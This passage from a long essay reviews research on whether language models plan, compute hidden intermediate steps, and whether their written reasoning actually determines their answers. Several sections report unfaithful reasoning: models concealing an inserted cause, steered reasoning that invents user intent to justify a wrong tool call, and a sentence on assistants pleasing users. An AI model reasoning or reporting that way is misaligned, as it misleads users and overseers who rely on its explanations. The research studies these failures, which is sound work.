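p × r − (1 − p) > 0, or p > 1/(r + 1)

With r equal to 2, the threshold is again a third. A coherent believer should answer all three versions alike.

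For the most capable models, the single number ranked the withheld answers correctly between 80 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable, and they often required a higher probability when the question mentioned a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models that Smolin and Wilder compared on this point, came closest to the thresholds it was given. This is a simple form of weighing, because the decision depends on both the probability and the stakes. But the questions specified the stakes, whereas someone asking about a job seldom says how much her mother's illness should count.

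As Smolin and Wilder acknowledge, a sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that the models believe anything. Some philosophers hold that belief requires suitable internal states as well as suitable behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose that a belief-like state should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model. Goldstein and Levinstein survey several proposed conditions for an internal state to represent the world, including that it carries information, affects behaviour, and has a structure that mirrors the thing represented. They argue that models meet these conditions well enough to provide strong evidence of representation.

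Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about desires. On a standard dispositional account, wanting something means tending to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A model whose advice changes with small changes in wording doesn't clearly tend towards anything, and they consider this instability perhaps the most serious threat to their case. One possible reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own goals. Another is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation. The second reply would allow the model to have desires but make its advice less trustworthy, because an assistant that wants to please would look for the answer the user hopes to hear. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes more confidently that almost all the theories it surveys allow language agents to have both beliefs and desires.

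Cappelen and Dever go furthest, holding that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from ordinary observation instead of a theory of mind: when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. They then argue that such abilities imply others. On their account, anything that reliably answers questions knows things, and so has beliefs. Answering is also an action, which involves intentions and therefore goals, and anything that can choose actions to suit its goals can reason. They don't think ChatGPT's mistakes refute this, because children also make things up and nobody doubts that children have minds.

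The whole argument depends on its first step, and critics will say that we observe only text that looks like an answer. Cappelen and Dever reply that people recognise one another's minds in the same way, without inspecting any neurons. Even if they are right, their conclusion is about what models can do in general, and it doesn't establish that a model reasoned its way to a particular recommendation. A person is also a full cognitive agent, but can still give fluent reasons for choosing a photograph that he had in fact rejected.

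Grzankowski and colleagues defend a more modest position. They treat the widespread habit of attributing mental states to models as evidence that models have them, though further findings could overturn it. They think this evidence justifies attributing knowledge, beliefs and desires to models in an undemanding sense, such as having an internal state with the right content and effects. They urge more caution about states that seem to need a richly integrated mind, such as consciousness, creativity, moral agency and rational deliberation. Their defence of models therefore does not extend to rational deliberation, the ability that matters most for advice. But weighing considerations may demand less than rational deliberation in their sense, since a weighted sum of pay, family and interest requires no self-awareness.

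### What the three views predict

If models learned to reason, researchers should find intermediate results inside them that the answer depends on. On problems too long to solve in a single pass, changing a step in the written reasoning should change the answer. A model's recommendation should depend on the strength of the considerations, including in unfamiliar cases, and should change little when the question is reworded but keeps its meaning.

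The view does not firmly imply that models know how they reason, or that they don't. People can multiply without knowing how their neurons do it, and Alexander notes that nobody could have discovered Claude's six-dimensional curve by asking Claude.

| Disputed point | Models complete patterns | Models play a character | Models learned to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the model | Links between features of a question and typical answers | Traits of the speaker, which affect how much each consideration counts | Intermediate results that the answer depends on |
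| Written reasoning | Often works as well when irrelevant or wrong | Usually agrees with the answer, but may be written to fit it | Decides the answer when the problem needs many steps |
| What moves choices | Familiar wording more than the strength of reasons | One set of weights per character | The strength of reasons, even in new cases |
| Explanations of choices | What people usually say, no better than an outsider's guess | What the character would say, accurate where its priorities drive the choice | Accurate only if the model also learned to track its own reasoning |

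A model may reason on some tasks and not on others. Training penalises it heavily for failing to multiply but only slightly for failing to weigh considerations when it gives advice. A program can also check the result of a multiplication, which it can't do for advice. A model could therefore reason through mathematics but still give advice mostly by following patterns in its training text or playing a character.

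## Does the model work anything out before the next word?

Some questions have a middle step that appears in neither the question nor the answer. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for example, a person has to think of Texas. If language models only link features of a question to typical answers, researchers should find no such step inside them, or find that changing it doesn't affect the answer. Researchers have looked for middle steps in models as they answer factual questions, do sums and write rhyming poems.

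### Texas between Dallas and Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin" in a single pass. It might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might have first identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital.

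To find out, the researchers built a copy of the model in which 30 million features do most of the computation its neurons did, because features are easier to interpret than neurons. They then graphed which features strengthened or weakened others on this prompt. In the graph, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with features for "capital" to push the model towards writing "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut that bypassed "Texas", so the model seemed to use both routes at once.

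The graph describes a copy of the model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening on the original. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Its answer therefore depended on its internal representation of a state that the prompt didn't name.

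The researchers chose this example from their successes, and they got a satisfying account of the model's workings for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports a broader test on newer Claude models. For each token in the vocabulary, its method finds the pattern of activations that, on average, makes the model more likely to write that token later. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" was active, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

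Across 50 such questions, a swap produced the matching new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70 per cent of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model uses the animal to find the number, and that the swap does not work merely because the "spider" pattern already contains some of the pattern for "8". Where a swap failed, the model may have taken a shortcut, or the patterns may have captured the concept badly.

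In longer problems, the intermediate results also appear in order. When Opus 4.5 completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the strongest pattern was first the one for 21, then the one for 42 about eight layers later (with the model's depth scaled to 100 layers), and finally the one for the answer, 49.

Much of what a model does needs no such steps. In another experiment from the same work, researchers removed the ten strongest patterns at every token, sparing words that the model was about to write. The most severe version reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but had almost no effect on multiple-choice tests or on judging whether a text was positive or negative. The view that models complete patterns may therefore be right for those last two tasks but wrong for two-step questions.

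Training can also produce methods unlike those taught in school. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates that the sum is near 92 and, in parallel, uses a memorised table to work out that a 6 and a 9 give a last digit of 5. Together these give 95. (When asked how it got the answer, the model describes carrying the one.) The parts are memorised associations, but their combination works for sums that were not in its training data. Lindsey and colleagues found that the same features were active when the model predicted the year in a journal citation from the volume number.

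### A rhyme chosen before its line

Researchers can use rhyming couplets to test whether a model prepares for a word several tokens before writing it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. If the model had been improvising, it would have written a sensible line and looked for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

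These features affected the whole line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the words before it. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and 70 per cent of the lines then ended with the injected word. For example, a poem about a bot named Claude then included the line "who tried to be helpful and green". However, they found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, so the model may not always plan, or their features may have missed some plans.

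Anthropic has since found similar plans in larger models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Claude Opus 4.6 to describe activations in words and another to turn the descriptions back into activations. At the line break after "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted both descriptions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. The line then ended in "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", so the edit did not always produce a coherent new plan.

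Results from open models, whose weights anyone can download, are more mixed. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 of them, each with between 1 and 32 billion weights. They averaged each model's activations at the end of many first lines that shared one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and steered the model with 1.5 times the difference between the two averages. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

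Maar and colleagues tested whether the middle of a line prepares for its rhyme by deleting the first line and the final word, then asking each model to finish what was left. Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance. They found a similar effect in ordinary answers, where steering a model towards a noun such as "heart" made it write "a" instead of "an" before the noun. They conclude that all language models with at least 1 billion weights plan ahead without writing the plan down.

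Steering at the last word of the first line can't establish that on its own. A model that doesn't plan could still use "wing" when producing the rhyme, so making "wing" resemble "night" would change the rhyme anyway. The line break is a better place to test because it contains no sound to rhyme with. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested both places in three families of open models. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read information about the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. When Ma and Rui replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme, up to 63 per cent of the lines in Gemma 3 27B switched to the new rhyme. Almost none did in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, although replacing the activations at the last word worked well.

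Most of these models therefore had information about the rhyme at the line break but did not use it there, which is why a successful probe is weak evidence about how a model decides. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested open models with at most 2.6 billion weights and also failed to find a plan at the line break. Replacing all the activations at that point moved the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin thinks this limits where the earlier finding applies but does not refute it.

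Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, call something planning only if an internal representation causes a later word and makes the model write earlier words that suit it. Qwen3 14B meets both conditions on a simple task. When the prompt is "Someone who handles financial records is", the model's features for "accountant" are active before it writes "an", and switching them off makes "an" less likely. Smaller models in the family often fail at such tasks even when they can identify the answer. For example, some computed that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

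Hanna and Ameisen could change a couplet's rhyme by steering, but the steered lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. This conflicts with the finding by Maar and colleagues, whose sample included the Qwen3 family. It may matter that Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so that only the words of the second line could suggest a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen left the steering on, which could have hidden a small contribution from those words.

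Hanna and Ameisen also offer a reason why planning might develop late. In pretraining, the true text always comes next, whatever the model predicted, so a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" receives one small penalty and never has to finish a sentence containing that mistake. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistakes, which should encourage planning more.

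### How many steps fit into one pass

A pass has a fixed number of layers, which must limit how many dependent steps it can contain. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many steps models learn to take without being shown the steps.

Their task is like finding the right road out of a town. Several roads leave the town, each passing through the same number of villages, and the model gets only a jumbled list of which places are neighbours. Suppose the list contains A–F, Town–B, F–K, Town–A, B–D and D–M, and the model must name the first village on the way to K. Neither A nor B alone gives the answer, but K is next to F, F is next to A, and A is next to the town, so the answer is A. That takes three steps, and longer roads take more. The model had to answer immediately, and training rewarded only the final answer.

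| Model and conditions | Most steps handled |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained only on this task | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3 32B, trained further on problems of one length | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, given a few solved examples and no written reasoning | 7 |
| Best models trained on five steps, then tested on longer roads | 8 |
| Models trained to write out the steps | 20, the most attempted |

The standard for success was generous, since a model only had to do detectably better than guessing for at least one number of roads. Even so, GPT-4o managed only two more steps than a transformer with 1.6 million weights. Increasing model size helped more with many roads than with long ones.

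The limit seems to come from training rather than from what the network could do. Models trained directly on six-step problems never did better than guessing, but models trained on five-step problems could solve some eight-step problems. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers learned to do at least 15 steps without writing them out, because their training mixed easy problems with hard ones. A model that gets credit only when the whole chain is right has almost no way to learn a long chain from scratch. Writing out the steps removes this difficulty, and models that did so learned to solve 20-step problems after only 20 training updates.

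Training also affects which written procedure a model learns well. In *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to find the shortest route across a map with up to seven layers of points. A model trained on about 340,000 maps with only the answers failed on large maps it had not seen. Models trained on written working did better, but those trained on the most efficient working did not do best.

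The efficient procedure goes through the map layer by layer, keeping the shortest route to every point, and takes 33 steps on average. A less efficient one follows a single route to the end, then goes back and revises, and takes 58 steps. With the same amount of training text, models that learned the longer procedure solved more new maps, even though they had seen about a third fewer examples. Padding the efficient procedure with repeated steps did not help, so the extra length was not the reason. Alberghi and colleagues found that models were more confident of each next token in the longer procedure, and suggest that this made it easier to learn. These were tiny networks copying procedures the researchers had supplied, but the result illustrates how next-token training can favour a procedure whose steps follow obviously from one another over a shorter one.

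### The pull of likely text

If a model has learned a procedure, it should apply it equally well whether the result is a common sentence or a strange one. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested this with a simple cipher, among other tasks. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one, even though the cipher's rule was the same in both cases.

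The effect can be pictured as a compromise between the evidence and how often each word appears in text. Suppose the coded letters favour the correct word by four to one over a more common word, but the more common word is nine times as frequent in writing. Multiplying the odds gives four to nine, so the correct word has a probability of only about 31 per cent. If the correct word were the more common one, the odds would be 36 to one in its favour, or about 97 per cent. Weighing evidence against frequency is sensible when reading a smudged letter, but it is a mistake when the decoding rule determines the answer exactly.

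The same team repeated its tests on OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to write reasoning before it answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning…* (2024), they report that o1 did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word. But o1 was still more accurate when the answer was likely or the task was common, and it wrote less reasoning in those cases, so training for reasoning had reduced the effect without removing it. Both GPT-4 and o1 are now old, so these figures are weak evidence of the size of the effect in current models.

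### The "Illusion of Thinking" and the proofs that followed

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which became the best-known argument that reasoning models do not really reason. They tested models on puzzles that could be made gradually harder, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The models did well on small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero, even when the prompt included a procedure for solving the puzzle.

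Critics objected that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution and that other puzzles required more text than the models could write. The Tower of Hanoi takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen. A solver that knew the procedure and made each move correctly 99.9 per cent of the time would finish ten discs without a mistake only about 36 per cent of the time, and would almost never finish fifteen. Accuracy can therefore collapse even when the solver understands the puzzle. But the Apple researchers also found that models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the sizes at which the models failed, and occasional mistakes do not explain this.

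The models in that dispute are obsolete. Bubeck says that newer ones don't have the problem, and told Quanta Magazine that it would be interesting to revisit the Apple results. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory published similar findings, argues that people need a system that applies a procedure reliably, whether or not they call that reasoning. This standard is more useful than the one in Apple's title, and the old models failed to meet it.

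In May 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had worked on it since the 1940s, and the model solved it in one attempt. By then, reasoning models had already won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao had used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 problems. AI systems have since solved older and more famous open problems.

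A long, correct proof is strong evidence that a model works things out, because most steps depend on earlier ones and a single bad step can ruin the proof. If a model got each of 200 steps right 99 per cent of the time and never corrected its mistakes, the whole proof would be right only about 13 per cent of the time. A model that produces such proofs must either be very reliable at each step or notice and repair its mistakes, and imitating the style of a proof isn't enough to do either.

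However, the models achieved these results by writing at length, not in a single pass. Some systems also rely on ordinary software to test their attempts. A model might be able to find a proof over thousands of tokens and still be unable to follow nine roads from village to village in a single pass.

### From working out to weighing

None of these experiments gave a model competing considerations to weigh. Austin is the capital of Texas, and nothing counts in favour of another city. A proof is either valid or invalid, so a strong step can't make up for a weak one. When someone is choosing a job, however, higher pay can make up for a longer journey to see their parents.

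One experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* comes closer because it involves a choice. The prompt listed past choices between A and B, ending with A, and included a statement that the last result had made the model either happy or sad. The model had to repeat or switch, answering with one letter. Before the answer, patterns for "repeat" were active in the happy version and patterns for "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these patterns reversed the choice in both versions. An unwritten decision therefore controlled what the model wrote, but that decision depended on only one consideration. Testing whether the model weighs considerations would have required adding an opposing one, such as a long record of good results from A, and varying how good those results were.

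The limit on unwritten steps does not rule out weighing the job question in a single pass, because a weighted sum takes few sequential steps. A network can multiply the differences in pay, family and interest of the work by their weights at the same time, and then add the results.

Answering immediately is harder when a consideration depends on a chain of facts. Suppose the user mentions that the new employer's only customer has just closed. The employer may therefore go bankrupt, the salary may stop, and the user may no longer be able to pay for her mother's carer. That last step changes the balance between pay and family. A model that has to give its verdict immediately could miss it, even if it weighs pay against family well, while a model that writes its reasoning first has a chance to work through the steps.

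A model's tendency to produce likely text could also distort the balance. If most published advice about better-paid jobs recommends taking them, a model may lean towards "Yes" for that reason alone, just as GPT-4 leaned towards familiar sentences when it decoded a cipher. This can be reasonable, because common advice is some evidence of what is wise, but it is a fault when the user has supplied a fact, like the closed customer, that makes the usual advice wrong.

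## Does the written reasoning decide the answer?

Writing out steps lets a model solve problems that are too long for a single pass. So when an assistant writes 400 tokens about rent, savings and a sick mother, then recommends turning down the new job, readers will naturally assume that the text led to the recommendation. That assumption contains three claims that each need their own evidence. The first is that writing the tokens improves the answer. The second is that the answer depends on what the tokens mean, since extra tokens might help just by giving the model more room to compute. The third is that the text includes the real reasons for the answer. An assistant could follow its written argument closely and still leave out the deciding factor, such as a hint that the user wanted to stay.

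### Reasoning text as working state

*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to someone in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds she loses all memory of what she has done. In each interval she can read the board, think, and add one word. She would probably write down intermediate results but not the mental arithmetic behind them, and she might use abbreviations that nobody else understands. Someone who read the board afterwards could easily misunderstand how she solved the problem.

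A model is in a similar position because each pass starts from the text alone. (Software usually keeps the activations from earlier tokens to save time, but the model would compute the same ones from the text.) Levy and colleagues therefore describe reasoning text as state, a programmer's term for the stored information a process needs to continue, which doesn't have to include how the process got there.

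They illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can compute each number from the earlier ones. To reach 42, it multiplies 1 by 14, 1 by 5, 2 by 2, 5 by 1 and 14 by 1, then adds the products. The program needs the first five numbers, but they don't show how it combined them. Another program might compute two numbers at a time and write down only the second. A third might add 10 to each number before writing it, giving 11, 11, 12, 15 and 24, and subtract 10 when reading it back. Reasoning text could likewise leave out most of the work, or the model could use it to encode something other than what a human reader takes it to mean.

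This shows how a text can be necessary for an answer without explaining it, but not whether that happens in language models. In the first program, 14 does mean 14. Models learn from human writing, where "her mother needs care" usually means that her mother needs care, so there is some reason to expect them to use words in the ordinary way. Experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

### Dots instead of reasons

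Researchers can separate the tokens from their meaning by replacing the reasoning with filler, such as a row of dots. In 2023, researchers found that this did not help commercial models, but it now helps larger models. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave two large open models questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and inserted dots or a count between the question and the answer. DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54 to about 72 per cent on questions of this kind, and from 31 to 61 per cent on small systems of equations. It rose only from 21 to 24 per cent when the model had to recall two facts and add them. Filler placed before the question did not help, presumably because the model processes those tokens before it reaches the question.

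A reader learns nothing from the dots, but the model's activations at the dots can hold intermediate results. When a question asked for the sum of two atomic numbers, Brauer and colleagues could usually read the first number from the activations at the early dots, the second from later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were often present but the sum was missing. The researchers also copied the activations at 100 dots from one question into another. The model then gave the answer to the first question 13 per cent of the time, so it was using what it had computed at the dots.

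Filler does not replace written steps, however. With dots, the intermediate results appeared in the same order across the layers as without filler, but spread over more positions. With written steps, each result appeared just before the model wrote it down. This fits the fixed depth of a pass, since dots add no sequential steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found similar limits in a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion weights. Filler did nothing on an arithmetic task where the model scored near zero, and lists of animals or fruits made it much worse at multiplication. Filler did not match ordinary written reasoning on any of the tasks.

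A weighted sum of pay, family and interest takes few sequential steps, so dots might help the model compute it. The 400 tokens about the job could therefore improve the recommendation partly by giving the model more positions to compute in, regardless of the tokens' content.

### Reasoning about the wrong maze

The best evidence that written reasoning can work without being meaningful comes from Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. They trained some models on 500,000 mazes with only the solutions, and others on the solutions plus the steps of A*, a standard search procedure that explores the most promising squares first. For a third group, they shuffled the search steps so that each maze came with those from a different maze.

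| Training text | New mazes solved | Solved mazes with a valid search record |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | – |
| Correct search records | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Records from other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |

The irrelevant records helped slightly more than the correct ones. Models trained on irrelevant records solved 11.7 per cent of cave-like mazes unlike those in training, while models trained on correct records solved none. Reinforcement learning then raised the scores on familiar mazes to 99.5 per cent with irrelevant records and 89.6 per cent with correct ones. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) describes a similar result in ordinary language models, which did better when trained on wrong reasoning with right answers than on right reasoning.

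This supports Kambhampati's prediction that the logic of the text is often unnecessary, but it doesn't show that an assistant's answers are independent of its written reasoning. The maze models were trained on records that never matched the problem, so training favored some other use of the tokens, perhaps the same use that DeepSeek V3 makes of dots. Models trained on correct records may still have relied on them. An assistant learns mostly from text in which the reasoning does bear on the conclusion.

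Changing an existing model's reasoning is therefore a more direct test. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Einstein was in more than 99 per cent of the answers. The researchers then started the model's reasoning with a sentence about avoiding Einstein and let the model continue. Across 50 such questions, the expected item now appeared in only 7 to 44 per cent of answers, depending on the model and the reason given. (The models seldom disclosed the inserted sentence as the cause if its reason was an outrageous one, such as hatred of humans.)

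These lists are closer to advice than a maze is, because they have no official right answer. But the inserted sentences specified what to leave out as well as why. DeepSeek-R1 dropped the item more often when the stated reason was hatred of humans than when it was a plausible one, which suggests that the force of the instruction mattered more than the quality of the argument. To test whether a reason can change the answer without an instruction attached, researchers would have to insert a consideration that doesn't state a conclusion, such as "her sister could move in with their mother", and see whether the recommendation changed.

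### Steps that change nothing

A text can affect the answer even if many of its sentences do not. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, measured the effect of each step by slightly changing the numbers in it. They recorded how much this changed the model's probability of giving its original answer, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the earlier steps altered too. The step's score is the average of the two changes:

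score = ½ × (change with earlier steps intact + change with earlier steps altered)

Suppose altering a step lowers the probability of the answer from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier steps are intact. The change has little effect because the rest of the working supports the same answer. When the earlier steps are wrong, altering the step might lower the probability from 0.40 to 0.10. The score is the average of the two drops, 0.02 and 0.30, which is 0.16.

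On a set of competition mathematics problems, about 35 per cent of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a very large open model, scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60 per cent of those written by the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. Another model kept most of its accuracy when the lowest-scoring half of the steps was removed, but its accuracy fell quickly when the highest-scoring steps were removed. The useful steps were mixed in with the decorative ones, so a reader could not identify them by position.

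"Decorative" may be too harsh for some of these steps, which were checks. If someone adds up a bill twice and gets the same total, the second addition changes nothing, but it would have mattered if the totals had differed. Other cases are much harder to defend as caution, because the model wrote a correct check and still gave the wrong answer that followed from altered numbers earlier in the text.

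### Decisions before the first word of reasoning

If a model settles on an answer before it writes out its reasoning, that reasoning may not decide the answer, even if it is sensible and relevant. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) looked for such early decisions in two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to use a software tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Sometimes the right tool was missing, or the user had left out information the tool needed.

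The researchers trained probes on the activations at the last position before the reasoning began, to predict whether the model would go on to use a tool. Given a random case in which it did and a random case in which it didn't, the probes scored the first higher more than 90 per cent of the time on two sets of test questions. In three of the four combinations of model and test, they did so more than 95 per cent of the time. The probes became less accurate shortly after the reasoning started, then recovered by the end. Their prediction at the start matched their prediction at the end more than 80 per cent of the time.

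To test whether this early signal had any effect, the researchers steered the models with the average difference between the activations before tool use and those before replies without a tool. They steered each model towards a tool in 100 cases where it had not used one, and away from a tool in 100 cases where it had. The table gives the percentage of decisions that flipped at the greatest strength:

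| Model | Test | Steered away from the tool | Steered towards the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58 | 79 |

(The paper's abstract gives the range as 7 to 79 per cent.) Steering with a pattern from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the effect did not come simply from disturbing the activations.

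In one case, the user wrote "play baby Shark" and the only available tool was a volume control. Without steering, Qwen3-4B reasoned that this tool could not play music and told the user so. With steering, its reasoning began the same way, noting that the request was for music, not a volume change. It then wrote that the user might want the song but that the available tool was the volume control, "So the correct action is to set the volume to 100." It then set the volume to 100.

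Esakkiraja and colleagues asked two other language models to classify how the steered reasoning differed from the original. On the When2Call test, the two judges agreed about 58 cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B use a tool. In 53 of them, the reasoning invented support, such as a detail or intention that the user had not expressed. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it. People have similarly explained why they preferred a photograph that they had actually rejected. Steering away from tool use more often produced long hesitation. For example, when asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the model questioned whether the city's name needed a state after it, wrote nearly three times as much as it had without steering, and finally asked for more information.

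The experiment does not establish that the decision was final before the reasoning began. The researchers took the steering pattern from that point but kept adding it while the model wrote, so it could have changed the reasoning, which then changed the decision. With reasoning switched off, the same steering flipped only 18 to 29 per cent of Qwen3-4B's decisions, compared with 26 to 62 per cent with reasoning on, which suggests that the reasoning contributed to the effect. If the text had only reported a decision already made, switching it off should have made less difference. The model may have started with a strong inclination, which the reasoning then pushed further in the direction of the steering.

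### Answers that models commit to in advance

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found that early commitment depends on the task. They tested five small models that had learned to follow instructions but had no special training in reasoning. The models answered yes-or-no questions of four kinds, with and without writing their reasoning first. The results for Gemma 2 9B illustrate the pattern:

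| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | How well a probe predicted the answer beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Is this statement about sport plausible? | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Does this conclusion follow from the premises? | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

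In the last column, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe did worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning helped most. Its scores on that task were even lower in the other four models, between 0.69 and 0.78. But the probe's scores don't exactly match how much reasoning helped. Qwen 2.5 7B's answers about anachronisms were perfectly predictable before it reasoned, yet reasoning still raised its accuracy by 12 percentage points.

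Steering along the probe's direction often reversed the answers. When Cox and colleagues steered a model towards accepting an implausible statement about Lionel Messi, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the statement was plausible. In other cases, the model stated correct facts but still drew the steered conclusion, which did not follow from them. These cases suggest that the answer can be independent of the written reasoning. However, the researchers also steered the tokens of the answer itself, so they may simply have pushed the model towards one word. Steering had little success in the one reasoning model they tried.

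They also tested whether the written reasoning still affects a model's answer when the model can answer without it. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most a fifth of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. On anachronisms, though, replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers in every model, even though the models could answer these questions without any reasoning text. Later reasoning can therefore change an answer that a model has committed to early.

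### What an early signal may mean

A question can also make a decision predictable before the model has made it. If a user asks for the weather and a weather tool is available, the model will probably use it, and a probe could predict this just by detecting those two facts. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, controlled for this by comparing their probe with a classifier that saw only the text. Their model, Qwen3-8B, followed a group conversation and had to decide whether to speak up, for example to correct a deadline everyone had got wrong, or to stay silent.

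Before the model wrote its reasoning, the probe ranked a case where the model would speak above one where it would not 66 per cent of the time. The text alone gave 63 per cent, so there was little sign that the model had already decided. After the reasoning, the probe's figure was 98 per cent, but this is less informative than the earlier figure because the probe may be detecting a conclusion the model has already written. For a version of the model trained to answer directly, the figure was above 99 per cent before it wrote anything.

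Mendi and Bent also cut the reasoning short or replaced it with neutral filler. Filler changed more decisions than cutting did, because without its usual reasoning this model tended to speak up almost every time. When they kept the first half of the original reasoning, decisions moved back towards those the model made with the full text. The content of the reasoning therefore had a modest influence, but much of its apparent effect came from the model having any reasoning at all.

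Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, raise a different problem with probes placed within the reasoning. Suppose a model is about to write "staying would be safer" before eventually recommending the move. Just before "staying", its activations must contain the information needed to produce that word, and a probe might register this as a decision to stay. Using puzzles with several candidate answers, Han and colleagues trained one probe to predict the candidate the model would name next and another to predict its final answer. They tested both just before the model named a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6 per cent of the time. The second was right 22.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 19 per cent for guessing.

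They also found the opposite when Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice questions of general knowledge. Probes predicted the final answer much better than the next option mentioned, even before the model had mentioned any option. The two experiments differed in model, task and type of probe, so it is unclear why the results reversed. The objection applies less to Esakkiraja and Cox, who probed the model before it began reasoning, when the next word was unlikely to be the answer. Still, predicting an answer does not by itself show when the model commits to it.

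### Influences that go unmentioned

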